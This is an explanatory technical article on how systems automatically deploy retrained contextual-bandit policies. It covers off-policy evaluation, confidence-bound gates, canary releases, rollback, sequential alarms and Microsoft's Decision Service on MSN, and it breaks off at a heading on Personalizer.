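# Automatic deployment of learned policies, and rollback to an earlier policy

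## How a system replaces its own policy, and what rollback means

Automatic policy deployment lets software put a newly learned decision rule into service without a person approving the change. Publishers use it to choose news stories, and researchers have begun to use it for robots. The person who writes an ordinary software update knows roughly what it should do, but a learned rule comes from data, and the software may replace it hundreds of times a day. That leaves open who decided what counts as good enough, who hears about a bad replacement, and who can stop or reverse one.

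A news site is one example of a system that replaces its own policy. Editors keep a pool of current stories, and software picks one to put at the top of the page for each visitor, using data such as the visitor's location and the topics of stories they have clicked before. The software shows the story, waits a set time for a click, and records the result. A learning program uses these records as they arrive to improve how stories are chosen. The site regularly installs the latest version, whose choices produce the next batch of records. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) calls the four steps explore, log, learn and deploy, and describes a Microsoft service that ran them on the MSN home page with a new version every five minutes.

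A *policy* is the rule that maps a situation to an action. The *incumbent* is the policy now in use, and a *candidate* is a new policy that might replace it. A *baseline policy* is a fixed, trusted policy used for comparison or as a fallback, and it need not be the incumbent. On the news site, it could be the editors' ordering. The *reward* is the number the system is designed to increase, here 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

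The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the application (here, the publisher), and an *end user* is a person on whom the policy's decisions fall (here, a reader). When a system deploys policies without user involvement, "user" means the operator. End users supply the clicks, but nobody consults them, and they may not know that the application contains a learned model, as Arnold, Boston and colleagues point out in *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020).

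### Why operators automate the replacement

A learned policy performs worse as its training data ages. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it, without updates, on the next two days. On the second day it achieved 73% of the click rate of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day 46%. News is an extreme case because stories disappear, and other operators can retrain less often. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) reports that once a day the American retailer Target retrains the policy that arranges its product pages.

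The other reason is labour. A site that installs a policy every five minutes makes 288 replacements a day, and an engineer who spent ten minutes on each would need 48 hours. Many operators also run many separate models. In *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms*, Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2025) studied a delivery company that forecasts demand in 32 areas of London from data that arrive every 15 minutes, and they note that platforms typically have thousands of such units. Engineers who can look after the models are scarce and expensive, so companies often settle for simple, worse models that nobody monitors. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people overreacted to forecasting losses, which would lead them to retrain unnecessarily. Their models forecast demand rather than choose actions, but engineers' time is also scarce when the models are policies.

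### Contextual bandits and the need to explore

The news problem is usually modelled as a *contextual bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied this model to Yahoo's front page. In each round the algorithm receives a description of the situation (the context), chooses one action, and observes the reward of that action only. If a visitor ignores a politics story, the result doesn't show whether the same visitor would have clicked on a sports story. When a program labels photographs, by contrast, the correct label is enough to judge every label the program might have given.

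A system that always shows the story it currently rates highest can therefore get stuck. If sport stories do badly by chance with the first fifty visitors, the system stops showing them and never collects the records that would correct the mistake. More data collected in the same way will not help. The remedy is to sometimes show stories that appear worse, which researchers call *exploration*, as opposed to *exploitation* of the system's current estimates.

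The simplest method is called epsilon-greedy. The software picks a story at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise shows the favourite. With epsilon at 10% and ten stories, each of the nine other stories appears 1% of the time and the favourite 91%. Some visitors get a worse front page as a result. Li and colleagues explain that exploration can reduce reward in the short term but increase it later, because the estimates improve.

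### Estimating a candidate's reward from old records

Random exploration has a second use, which matters more for automatic deployment. It lets the operator use records from another policy to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed, before the candidate serves any visitors. This is called *off-policy evaluation*.

For each event the software must log the situation x, the action a, the reward r, and the probability p with which the policy in service chose that action. The *inverse propensity estimator* then scores a candidate policy π over N logged events:

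V(π) = (1/N) × Σ 1{π(x) = a} × r / p

The term in braces is 1 when the candidate would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise. The estimate is therefore an average over all logged events, in which each event counts as its reward divided by the probability of the logged action if the candidate would have taken that action, and as 0 if not.

Take four visitors and two stories, A and B, each shown with probability 0.5. The candidate always chooses B.

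| Visitor | Story shown | Click (reward) | Candidate agrees? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | no | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | yes | 0 / 0.5 = 0 |
| 3 | A | 0 | no | 0 |
| 4 | B | 1 | yes | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |

The candidate scores (0 + 2) / 4 = 0.5, an estimated one click for every two visitors.

The division corrects for the visitors who never saw B. Each visitor had a one-in-two chance of seeing it, so each one who did counts as two. More generally, an event on which the candidate's action would earn r contributes r/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is p × r/p = r. The estimate is therefore right on average, whatever policy produced the records, as long as p is correct and never zero for an action the candidate might take. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) traces the method to work by Horvitz and Thompson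 in 1952.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off with only four visitors. If the fourth visitor had not clicked, the candidate would have scored 0, and if the second had clicked as well, it would have scored 1. A policy that always chooses A also scores 0.5 on these records, so they give no reason to prefer either policy. Small probabilities make the problem worse, because a click on a story that appears 1% of the time counts as 100 clicks. Carefully designed systems therefore compare confidence bounds, which are limits that hold for the true value with a stated probability, rather than the estimates alone.

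With this method, an operator can use one set of records to score any number of candidate policies. An ordinary A/B test, which sends some visitors to one policy and some to another, needs fresh traffic for every policy it compares. Rath and colleagues nevertheless call offline comparison "inherently infeasible", because Target's records contain rewards only for actions that the deployed policy took. That description fits Target's system but not contextual bandits in general. Target's algorithm computes a score for each of 18 page modules, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and displays the top seven. Given the same data and the same shopper, it always makes the same choice, so there is no useful probability to divide by. Target ran a live test for almost two weeks instead. An operator's choice of exploration method therefore determines whether it can compare policies offline, and it makes that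 choice before any candidate exists.

### Gate, limited exposure, rollback

An operator can catch a bad policy before it enters service, while it handles a small share of the traffic, or after it has taken over.

A *gate* is a check that a candidate must pass before it enters service. In *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist from Google, Breck, Cai and colleagues call for an automated system that approves or rejects each new model. They recommend a tight comparison with the previous version, to catch sudden drops, and a looser threshold on a validation set, to catch slow decline. A comparison with the previous version alone would miss slow decline. If a gate tolerates a loss of 1% and each version is 0.5% worse than the last, every candidate passes, and after twenty replacements performance has fallen by almost a tenth. Google's *Production ML systems*, a guide for developers, also treats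 sudden and slow degradation as separate things to test for.

No gate can establish how a candidate policy will perform once deployed, because the gate's data are always older than the traffic the candidate will meet. Operators therefore use *limited exposure*, which engineers often call a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. In its worked example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. If that version receives 5% of the traffic, the service as a whole fails on only 1% of requests. The fault can be missed in the overall failure rate, so the operator has to measure the new and old versions separately.

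Robots need a variant of traffic splitting, since a laboratory may have one machine and no traffic to divide. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), the candidate gets a fixed number of trials. It attempts a skill first, and the incumbent or a scripted motion takes over if it fails. The robot may then finish the task even if the candidate failed, so the system has to judge the candidate on the skill and not just on the finished task. If the candidate falls short, the algorithm returns "REVERT". This ends the trial but isn't a rollback, because the incumbent never left service.

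*Rollback* means returning to a previously deployed policy after its replacement has entered service. *Fallback* means switching to a baseline policy or a default action when an error or a doubt arises. AWS's *Continuous deployment*, a checklist from Amazon's cloud business, makes a similar distinction, in which a rollback restores an earlier deployed version and a fallback replaces the model with "a strong heuristic". For the news site, rollback restores the policy from five minutes ago, and fallback restores the editors' ordering. If clicks have been falling for a week, the policy from five minutes ago is nearly as bad as the one in service. The editors' ordering is not involved in that decline, though it may well get fewer clicks than a learned policy that works well.

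Automatic rollback also needs a reliable trigger, which is hard to build. Google warns against relying on a comparison of results before and after the change, because time itself is one of the largest causes of variation. A policy installed on Monday may look better or worse only because the weekend has ended. Agarwal and colleagues suggest instead using the inverse propensity estimator to estimate how the previous best policy would have done on the same visitors, and rolling back if the new one falls too far short. They do not report a system that did this. Arnold and colleagues add that a meaningful signal of quality is often not available at all. Clicks arrive in minutes, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake.

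Even with a perfect trigger, rollback protects only later users, not those the bad policy has already served. The robot study *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) observes that a gate inspects a candidate before it is exposed, while a detector of falling performance can react only afterward.

### Where people come in

In some systems, a person approves each change. Software engineers distinguish continuous delivery, which requires manual approval before a change reaches production, from continuous deployment, which does not (AWS, *Understanding CI/CD*). *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system for robot policies in which a software agent reads the test results and recommends deploying, holding, rolling back or collecting more data. The operator confirms any deployment or rollback.

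People may instead set the rules in advance. They choose the reward, the permitted actions, the rate of exploration, and the thresholds for the gate and the rollback, and the software applies them. At Target, staff picked the 18 modules from which the policy selects. Or people may review the records afterwards and change the rules or the policy if they dislike what they find. The system that Hu and colleagues propose combines these roles. A statistical test raises an alert when forecasts deteriorate, and an engineer can then decide whether to retrain. The engineer also monitors how often retraining happens.

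The usual vocabulary of human oversight fits these roles only loosely, because most of it concerns single decisions. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses "human-in-the-loop" for a person who approves each decision before it takes effect, "human-on-the-loop" for one who monitors in real time, and "human-in-command" for the broader work of shaping how a system is used and evaluated. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds "human-out-of-the-loop" for a system that runs without direct human input. A doctor might approve every treatment a policy recommends while the policy updates itself each night without approval. An engineer might approve every new policy for a news site without ever seeing the stories it chooses. The news loop with no approvals is human-out-of-the-loop for both story choices and policy updates, but its publisher can still be in command.

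Setting the gate's thresholds probably gives the operator more control over what reaches end users than approving each change, though it means deciding how bad a policy may be before seeing any of the policies. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that adding a human to a process does not in itself produce better outcomes. It cites a study of 27 radiologists whose accuracy in reading mammograms fell significantly when the software's suggestion was wrong. An engineer who had to approve 288 candidates a day, each with a favourable score beside it, would probably do no better, and would soon be approving whatever the gate had passed. Someone who reviews the records once a day may find that dozens of policies have already followed the one at fault.

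## Statistical tests that decide whether a new policy may replace the old one

An automatic gate needs a rule for deciding whether to deploy a candidate policy when estimates of its performance are uncertain. Researchers have based such rules on confidence bounds, since a candidate's higher estimate may be due to chance. The operator decides in advance how bad a policy may be and how often the gate may be wrong, and the software checks whether the recorded data provide enough evidence to approve the candidate.

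### A performance floor and a separate test set

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the operator choose two numbers: a performance floor and an error rate δ, such as 5%. The probability that their algorithm returns a policy whose true performance is below the floor is then at most δ. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, an overview of research at Adobe, set out the steps:

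1. Put a fifth of the logged records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search for a single candidate policy, using only the training set.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on that candidate's performance, using only the test set.
4. If the bound is at or above the floor, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the incumbent stays in service.

Suppose a news site shows one of two stories at random, the floor is a click rate of 5%, and δ is 5%. A candidate scores 5.6% on the test set. With 10,000 test records, a standard lower bound for the true rate is 5.06%, so the site installs the candidate. With 4,000 records, the same score gives a bound of 4.74%, so the site keeps the incumbent. The candidate may well be better in the second case too, but the site doesn't yet have enough evidence.

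The split matters because the best of many candidates usually looks better than it is. If 100 candidates all have a true click rate of 5%, and the estimates are typically off by half a percentage point, the highest estimate will be about 6.25% on average. An operator who checks that candidate on the same records will see a clear improvement where none exists, while new records would give an estimate near 5%. Theocharous and colleagues make the same point about error rates. If two policies are tested on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong pass can reach 10%, and a real search covers far more than two policies. With the split, only one candidate reaches the test set, so the search can cover any number of policies without raising the error rate.

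*Robust Generalization and Safe Query-Specialization in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2021) describes an extreme case, a search-engine model that memorises a separate ranking for each query. After a single click on a result for a query, the model puts the clicked document at the top, although one click is very weak evidence. This model always gets the highest possible score on the records it learned from.

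The search in step 2 looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those likely to pass the test. If none is likely to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted lower bound. Candidates that differ greatly from the incumbent rarely pass, because the logs hold little evidence about them. The problem is worse for policies that serve the same person over many visits, because the estimator multiplies together one probability ratio per visit. If the candidate gives every logged action a probability of 0.6 where the incumbent gave 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 after one visit and about 38 after twenty. A few users can then dominate the estimate. The algorithm therefore blends the candidate with the initial policy when data are scarce, which limits how far any action's probability can move.

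The operator also has to choose a formula for the bound. Theocharous and colleagues compared three on simulated, heavily skewed data, with an allowed error rate of 5% and 100,000 trials at each sample size. A formula that makes no assumptions about the shape of the data was never wrong, but its bound is much lower than it needs to be, which delays the deployment of good candidates. A bound based on Student's t-test was too cautious with few samples, and its error rate approached 5% with more. A third method, which resamples the data to estimate the uncertainty, had an error rate near 5% at every sample size. Theocharous and colleagues call the last two methods "semi-safe" because they rest on false but reasonable assumptions.

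### Repeating the test

The algorithm repeats these steps to improve a policy more than once. The best approved policy serves a fixed number of users, the software adds their records to the two data sets, and the search begins again. A new policy replaces the current one if it passes the test and has higher predicted performance than every policy approved so far.

In the basic version, the floor stays at the estimated performance of the first policy. This prevents the gradual decline that occurs when each version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. But the guarantee covers only drops below the floor. If the click rate has risen from 5% to 7%, a replacement that brings it back to 6% doesn't count as an error. An operator who wants to protect the improvement has to raise the floor.

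Adobe's researchers tested the repeated version on a simulator trained with data from a Fortune 50 company's website. On each visit, up to 20 per user, the policy received 31 numbers describing the user and chose between two classes of advertisement. A policy that chose at random got a click on about 0.38% of visits. With δ at 5%, the resampling method could certify an improvement from the records of as few as 50 users, while the formula without assumptions needed the most data.

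Those results come with a weaker guarantee than the theory provides, because the version in the experiment reused test records from earlier rounds. These records had already helped to decide which policy entered service and which candidate came next, so the test was no longer independent of the search. Theocharous and colleagues expected the resulting bias to be small, and they preferred a test set that grew with each round. That may be reasonable for advertisements, but an operator with more at stake would want to know that the 5% was now an approximation.

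### Limits on particular harms

High Confidence Policy Improvement puts a limit on average reward, and a policy can raise the average while doing something the operator would never accept. In *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed a broader class of methods. They named them *Seldonian algorithms*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The operator writes one or more functions g, each of which is positive when the system behaves in an undesirable way, and sets an error rate δ for each. For every such function, the algorithm has to satisfy

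Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns. Within these limits it searches for the highest reward, and it may return "No Solution Found". The 2015 algorithm is the special case in which g is the floor minus the policy's performance.

One example in the 2019 paper is a policy that adjusts insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The operator can limit dangerously low blood sugar directly, instead of guessing how many points of reward to subtract for each episode. The method still covers only harms the operator has thought of and can measure.

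A refusal, or "No Solution Found", can mean that there are too few records, that the limits are too strict, or that the learning program has stopped finding improvements. The old policy stays in place in all three cases, so unless the operator is notified of refusals, a system that has stopped improving may look much like one that is working well.

### Comparing the candidate with the incumbent

The Safe Exploration Algorithm compares the candidate policy with the current policy instead of with a fixed floor. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance and an upper bound on the current policy's performance. The candidate takes over only if its lower bound is at least as high as the current policy's upper bound, so it can't be worse if both bounds hold. Each bound fails with probability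 at most δ, so the probability of installing a worse policy at any one time is at most 2δ, or 10% when δ is 5%.

How soon a candidate can pass depends on how the incumbent explored. The distance between an estimate and its bound has two parts. One reflects how much the rewards vary. The other is

7b ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

where t is the number of records and b is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest probability of any logged action. If every action had a probability of at least 0.5, this part falls below one percentage point after about 1,700 records. If some actions had a probability of only 1%, it takes about 86,000. An operator who explores cautiously to spare today's visitors may therefore have to wait much longer for a better policy.

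The proof has two gaps when the algorithm runs for a long time. The 90% applies to a single comparison, but the algorithm repeats the comparison after every interaction. The published pseudocode also has no separate test set. The algorithm updates the candidate with each new record and then evaluates it on a log that includes that record, so a bound derived for a policy fixed in advance doesn't strictly apply. Despite these gaps, Jagerman and colleagues observed no bad deployments in their experiments.

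Those experiments used simulated feedback on text classification and document ranking. In the noisiest ranking test, simulated users who looked at a document clicked on it 40% of the time if it was irrelevant and 60% of the time if it was highly relevant. The table compares the algorithm with an online learner that changed its rankings without any gate. It shows how much each differed from the baseline policy in ranking quality, averaged per query over ten million queries. Quality is scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant documents are nearer the top.

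| Data set | Safe Exploration Algorithm | Online learner without a gate |
|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K | 0.000 | +0.085 |
| Yahoo Webscope | 0.000 | +0.040 |
| Istella-s | 0.000 | −0.014 |

The gated algorithm never deployed a new policy here. This protected users on Istella-s, where almost 90% of the documents are irrelevant, but users on the other two data sets missed a substantial improvement.

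Jagerman and colleagues also ran a version that compared the estimates alone, without the confidence bounds, and it gained nothing in these tests either. The bounds therefore don't explain the missed gains. The learning method probably couldn't cope with so much noise. In less noisy tests, the version without bounds often did better because it deployed sooner. With moderately noisy clicks on MSLR-WEB10K, it gained 0.093 per query, against 0.063 with the bounds. It didn't fall below the baseline in any of the experiments.

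That is evidence against using strict bounds everywhere, although the experimental setup favored the simpler rule. Jagerman and colleagues deliberately weakened the ranking baseline by training it on 0.1% of the training data. When the old policy is weak, most candidates that look better really are better. A mature service has fewer improvements left to find, so more of its apparent improvements will be due to chance.

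### Measuring the difference directly

Some of the delay is avoidable. Oosterhuis and de Rijke observe that the Safe Exploration Algorithm uses two bounds to make one decision, and they instead put a single bound on the difference in performance between the two policies. If the lower bound on the candidate's improvement is above zero, it may replace the old policy.

The single bound needs less data because both estimates come from the same visitors. Suppose a site shows one of two stories at random, about 10% of visitors click, and the candidate and the incumbent would choose the same story for 90% of visitors. Those visitors' clicks cancel when the site subtracts one estimate from the other, but separate bounds count the noise from them twice. The standard deviation per visitor is about 0.44 for each policy's estimate and 0.2 for the difference. Separate bounds add the uncertainties of the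 two estimates, and the number of records required rises with the square of the total, so the single bound needs roughly a nineteenth as many. In one of Oosterhuis and de Rijke's simulated settings, it needed about a tenth as many. The advantage shrinks as the policies become less alike.

Their system also decides separately for each query. It can use the memorised ranking for a popular query and keep a general model, or the original policy, for a rare one. They cite a finding that 97% of queries received fewer than ten clicks in six months, so a model that performs well on average might still perform poorly for most queries.

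They train a version of each model on part of the clicks and test it on the rest. If it passes, they deploy a version retrained on all the clicks, without testing that version. They assume the retrained version is better because it was trained on more data, and it usually will be.

### Changing only part of the incumbent

Another way to handle doubtful cases is for the candidate to keep the incumbent's choice wherever the evidence is weak. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy choose one of two treatments or abstain. The algorithm first finds the policy with the highest estimated reward and a group of others that score almost as well. Where these policies disagree about a person, the records don't show clearly which treatment is better, and the final policy may abstain. To encourage abstention during training, the algorithm gives it the average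 reward of the two treatments plus a small bonus.

A trusted baseline policy makes the decision wherever the learned policy abstains. The algorithm tests this combined policy on separate data, using a bound on its improvement over the baseline. It tries several bonuses for abstaining, from small to large, and returns the first policy that passes. With a larger bonus, the learned policy abstains more often, so the combined policy differs less from the baseline. Each attempt adds a chance of error, so the algorithm divides the allowed error rate among the attempts. The experiments used five bonuses and a total error rate of 5%, which leaves 1% for each.

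Sawarni and colleagues used only synthetic data to compare this abstaining method with two versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement and a simpler method that picks the policy with the highest estimated reward and tests it. With 500 records or fewer, the simpler method did best. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements most often, and its improvements were larger on average. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. The method handles only two actions so far.

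### Ordering rules written by a language model

In the systems described so far, a learning program adjusts the parameters of a policy. In *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the policy as a short computer program that decides how much stock a business should order, given what it has on hand and what is on its way. A person can read the program, but nobody has to approve it.

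A shop's ordering rule is easier to test than a policy on a news site. The rule has little effect on what customers want to buy, so the software can replay past demand under any rule and calculate what it would have cost, without random exploration. The main difficulty is that sales records understate demand on days when the shelf was empty, so Huang and colleagues had to estimate the missing sales in their retail data.

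In each period, the language model writes a rule, receives the rule's cost when replayed on past data, and writes another. A new rule becomes the leading candidate if it passes two tests. The lower bound on its saving over a reference rule must exceed an allowance for differences between the past and the coming period. The new rule must also beat the current leader by that allowance plus a minimum improvement. If no rule passes the test against the reference, the business uses the reference rule, which a manager can choose for each period.

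This design tests many candidates on the same records, so it widens the bounds to compensate. With 60 attempts, five classical rules and the incumbent, there can be up to 125 comparisons. At a 5% error rate, the standard formula in the paper then makes each bound only about 1.5 times as wide as for a single comparison. But the language model writes each new rule after seeing how the earlier ones scored, so it can gradually fit the quirks of one stretch of history. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that the bounds remain valid during this search. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues also used a practical adjustment of the bounds because the history was short.

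They tested the system on 30 synthetic cases and 30 cases from retail data, each time choosing a rule from past demand and applying it to the next 30 days. It beat the best of five classical rules in 25 of the synthetic cases and 20 of the retail cases. In the cases it won, costs fell by an average of 15.9% and 9.2% respectively.

The figure of 25 may also overstate the language model's performance. Huang and colleagues scored several saved versions of the model on the same 30 synthetic cases, and the best won 25. A later version won 20 (67%). If they chose the version by these scores, its score is biased upward, like that of the best of many candidate policies. The retail cases are probably a better guide to what a business could expect.

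### Errors over many replacements

A 5% error rate per decision adds up when an automatic system makes many decisions. If twenty bad candidates arrive and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one enters service is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is lower if most candidates are good, because only bad ones can be wrongly accepted. But the operator rarely knows what share of the candidates is good, and that share is likely to fall as the easy improvements run out.

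"High Confidence Policy Improvement" originally put the maximum chance of an error over k rounds at 2δ, regardless of the number of rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. At 5% per round, the limit reaches 100% after twenty rounds and no longer guarantees anything. Thomas adds that the formula behind the 64% figure has not been shown to hold for this algorithm, because its rounds share training data and so aren't independent.

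An operator can instead set an error rate for a whole period and divide it among the decisions. The news site with 288 replacements a day could keep the daily total at 5% by allowing about 0.017% for each. For a typical bound, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so each test would need about three times as many records as a test at 5%. If the number of replacements has no limit, the operator can allow 5% divided by k(k + 1) for the kth decision. The first decision gets 2.5%, the twentieth gets about 0.012%, and the total never exceeds 5%.

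The supply of new data is probably a harder constraint. The strict version of the repeated algorithm empties its test set after each replacement, so a site that changes its policy every five minutes would have only five minutes of clicks to test the next one. The site can replace its policy less often, reuse old records and accept a weaker guarantee, or use a gate that has no guarantee.

### When the past is a poor guide

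All of these calculations assume that the logged data are representative of future data. Theocharous and colleagues tested this assumption on about 300,000 visits to the website of a hotel and entertainment company. They estimated the click rate that a new policy would have had at each point over several days. The estimate started at about 10%, fell almost to zero, and then recovered most of the way. A confidence bound computed from the first day would have been badly wrong for the next, however many records it used.

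Forecasting the policy's performance from its recent trend reduced the typical error from 0.036 to 0.025. On data from a bank, where no such trend was found, forecasting did as well as a simple average. These forecasts come without a guarantee. The paper describes high-confidence forecasting as infeasible in complete generality, because a guarantee requires some restriction on how the world may change.

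InvEvolve's allowance is one such restriction. If the difference between past and future stays within the allowance, a certified rule will not do worse than the reference. The operator must still choose the allowance's size, and basing it on past changes assumes that future changes will be no larger. Abstention also offers some protection. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for shifts in outcomes up to a given size, maximising the worst-case reward is equivalent to training with a bonus of half that size. That result covers small shifts, but the hotel's click rate fell by nearly its whole value.

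Any flaw in the reward also affects the gate's decision. Theocharous and colleagues compared two policies for choosing offers on bank websites. One was designed to get a click on the current visit, and the other to get the most clicks from each customer over repeated visits. The first scored better on clicks per visit and the second on clicks per customer. Two gates using the same records but different measures could therefore approve different policies, each with 95% confidence. Neither measure shows whether customers benefited from the offers they accepted. The operator has to choose between the measures, and more data will not reveal whether that choice was wrong.

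### Alarms that software checks continuously

An operator may also add an alarm that triggers a rollback when performance falls. Repeated decisions are a bigger problem here, because software may check the alarm every few seconds. An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate if the operator checks the result once, after a number of observations fixed in advance. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated that ten evenly spaced checks raise the rate to about 19%. With unlimited checks, the test is certain to eventually trigger the rollback of a policy that has nothing wrong with it.

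A *sequential test* keeps the false-alarm rate under control however often anyone looks. Suppose a service normally fails on 1% of requests, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 2%. The software starts with a score of 1. After each failure it multiplies the score by 2, because a failure is twice as likely at the higher rate. After each success it multiplies the score by 0.98/0.99, which lowers it slightly. If the failure rate is still 1%, these changes balance, and the expected score remains 1:

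0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most one in twenty, by Ville's inequality. The software can check the score after every request and roll back as soon as it reaches 20. If the failure rate has risen to 2%, a rollback takes about 770 requests on average. For a version that fails on 20% of requests, like the faulty one in Google's canary example, it takes about 23.

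*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the sequential tests Netflix uses for canary releases of software. Netflix can monitor a release continuously and stop it early if the new version is faulty, with a fixed limit on the chance of a false alarm. One measure is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The test compares the whole distribution of delays, so it can detect a release that makes only the slowest starts slower, even if the average barely changes.

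The same mathematics can work for learned policies, but the comparison is harder to arrange. Netflix keeps the old version running during the test. When a new policy takes over, the operator can compare it with the old one only by keeping some visitors on the old policy or by estimating the old policy's performance from exploration records, as Agarwal and colleagues suggested. Limiting false alarms also doesn't prevent missed declines, and a small decline may take days to trigger the alarm. The operator also needs to decide beforehand which earlier version the software should restore.

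## Microsoft and Google services that retrain and replace their own policies

Microsoft and Google have built services that retrain policies and deploy the new versions to live traffic without anyone approving each change. Microsoft's Decision Service, its successor Azure Personalizer and Google's SmartChoices all learn contextual-bandit policies from exploration records, so they can estimate how a candidate policy would perform. The Decision Service showed these estimates on a dashboard. Personalizer compared them using a fixed rule set by Microsoft, while SmartChoices checks them against rules written by each operator.

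### The Decision Service on the MSN home page

The Decision Service ran the explore, log, learn and deploy loop on the MSN home page, which had tens of millions of users. Each web server held a copy of the current policy and chose stories with it in about 0.2 milliseconds. A second program waited ten minutes for a click and then passed the finished record to the learning program. The service produced a new policy every five minutes, so within about 15 minutes a click could affect what other readers saw.

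The ten-minute wait applied to every story, even one clicked after two seconds. Without it, records of quick clicks would reach the learning program first and bias it towards stories that people click quickly. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this problem by releasing the clicks on the two most popular articles early. The policy's estimated performance in training was then 1.3 times its performance on test data.

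MSN ran an A/B test of the service against the editors' ordering, which had beaten earlier attempts to use machine learning, before adopting it. Over two weeks, the click rate rose by more than 25% on one segment of the page, the Slate, and by 5.3% on another, the Panel. The Panel received ten times as much traffic, so if both segments started with similar click rates, it gained about twice as many clicks as the Slate. The number of visits per user and the average length of a visit held steady or improved. MSN made the service the default for all logged-in users in early 2016, and Agarwal and Langford, two of its developers, later put the increase in clicks at 26%.

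The system had to pass the A/B test, and people decided whether it had. But the test evaluated the learning system as a whole, not individual policies. At one replacement every five minutes, a two-week test covers about 4,000 policies, and the result is their average. The daily improvement on MSN varied between 18% and 55%. Even a daily figure might not reveal a policy that did badly for five minutes before the next one replaced it.

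The editors still chose the pool of stories and could lock a story in place when news broke, but they had no part in deciding when one policy replaced another.

### A dashboard instead of a gate

Agarwal and colleagues do not describe any test that a new MSN policy had to pass before the web servers used it. A strict statistical test would have blocked most new policies, because five minutes of traffic provides too little evidence about a small change.

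Suppose the site gets 1,000 requests a second, 30 stories compete for the top position, 5% of visitors click, and a new policy picks a different story for one visitor in twenty. MSN set epsilon at 33%, so any story other than the favourite appears about 1.1% of the time. If the new policy raises the click rate from 5% to 5.5% for the visitors it affects, the overall rate rises by only 0.025 percentage points. With five minutes of records, the estimate of that difference has a standard error of about 0.09 points. The policy would need almost three hours of records to have an even chance of passing a test with a 5% error rate, and by then the site would have installed more than thirty later versions.

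The Decision Service's learning program could run off-policy evaluation on incoming records for any other policy, including a "safe" one that the operator trusted, and a dashboard displayed the results live. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this by replaying MSN data through a running copy of the service. They compared the learned policy with three fixed rules, which always showed the first, second or third story in the editors' order. Each new estimate appeared within about ten seconds on average.

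In a replay of a full day, the learned policy overtook the editors' first choice after 65,000 interactions, which would take about a minute at 1,000 requests a second. It finished the day 42% ahead. The estimates were very noisy at first, so an automatic trigger that acted on the first few seconds of data could have rolled back a good policy.

Automatic rollback was still only a suggestion. Several customers planned to install alerts, but none had them in production when the paper was published. Without alerts, someone had to watch the dashboard to notice that a policy was performing worse than the safe one.

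The service had the parts needed for a manual rollback. It stored each policy under its own identifier, recorded which policy had made each decision, and could supply either the latest version or an earlier one. Engineers could also replay past decisions exactly, including the random choices. Agarwal and colleagues used such replays to trace a poorly performing MSN model to a bug that had reset the range of its predictions.

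### When the records are wrong

Any automatic gate or rollback would also have depended on accurate records. Agarwal and colleagues had encountered four kinds of recording error, and they simulated each one by altering a day of MSN training data. They compared the policy's estimated performance in training with its estimated performance on unaltered test data. With correct records, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

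| Error in the records | How the researchers simulated it | Factor by which the estimates differed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability | Override 10% of the recorded choices | 3.0 |
| Choice used as an input | Add an input that marks the chosen story | 8.7 |
| Changed input | Replace the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| Missing input | Remove the users' demographic data | 2.4 |

The first error can happen when an editor locks a story. The system may record the editor's story with the probability of the story the policy had chosen, so the inverse propensity estimator divides by the wrong number. A confidence bound does not protect against this error, because it accounts for chance but assumes the probabilities are right. More traffic would only tighten the bound around the wrong value. The Decision Service reduced this risk by recording each choice when the policy made it, before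 an editor or another program could change it.

### Personalizer's two kinds of update

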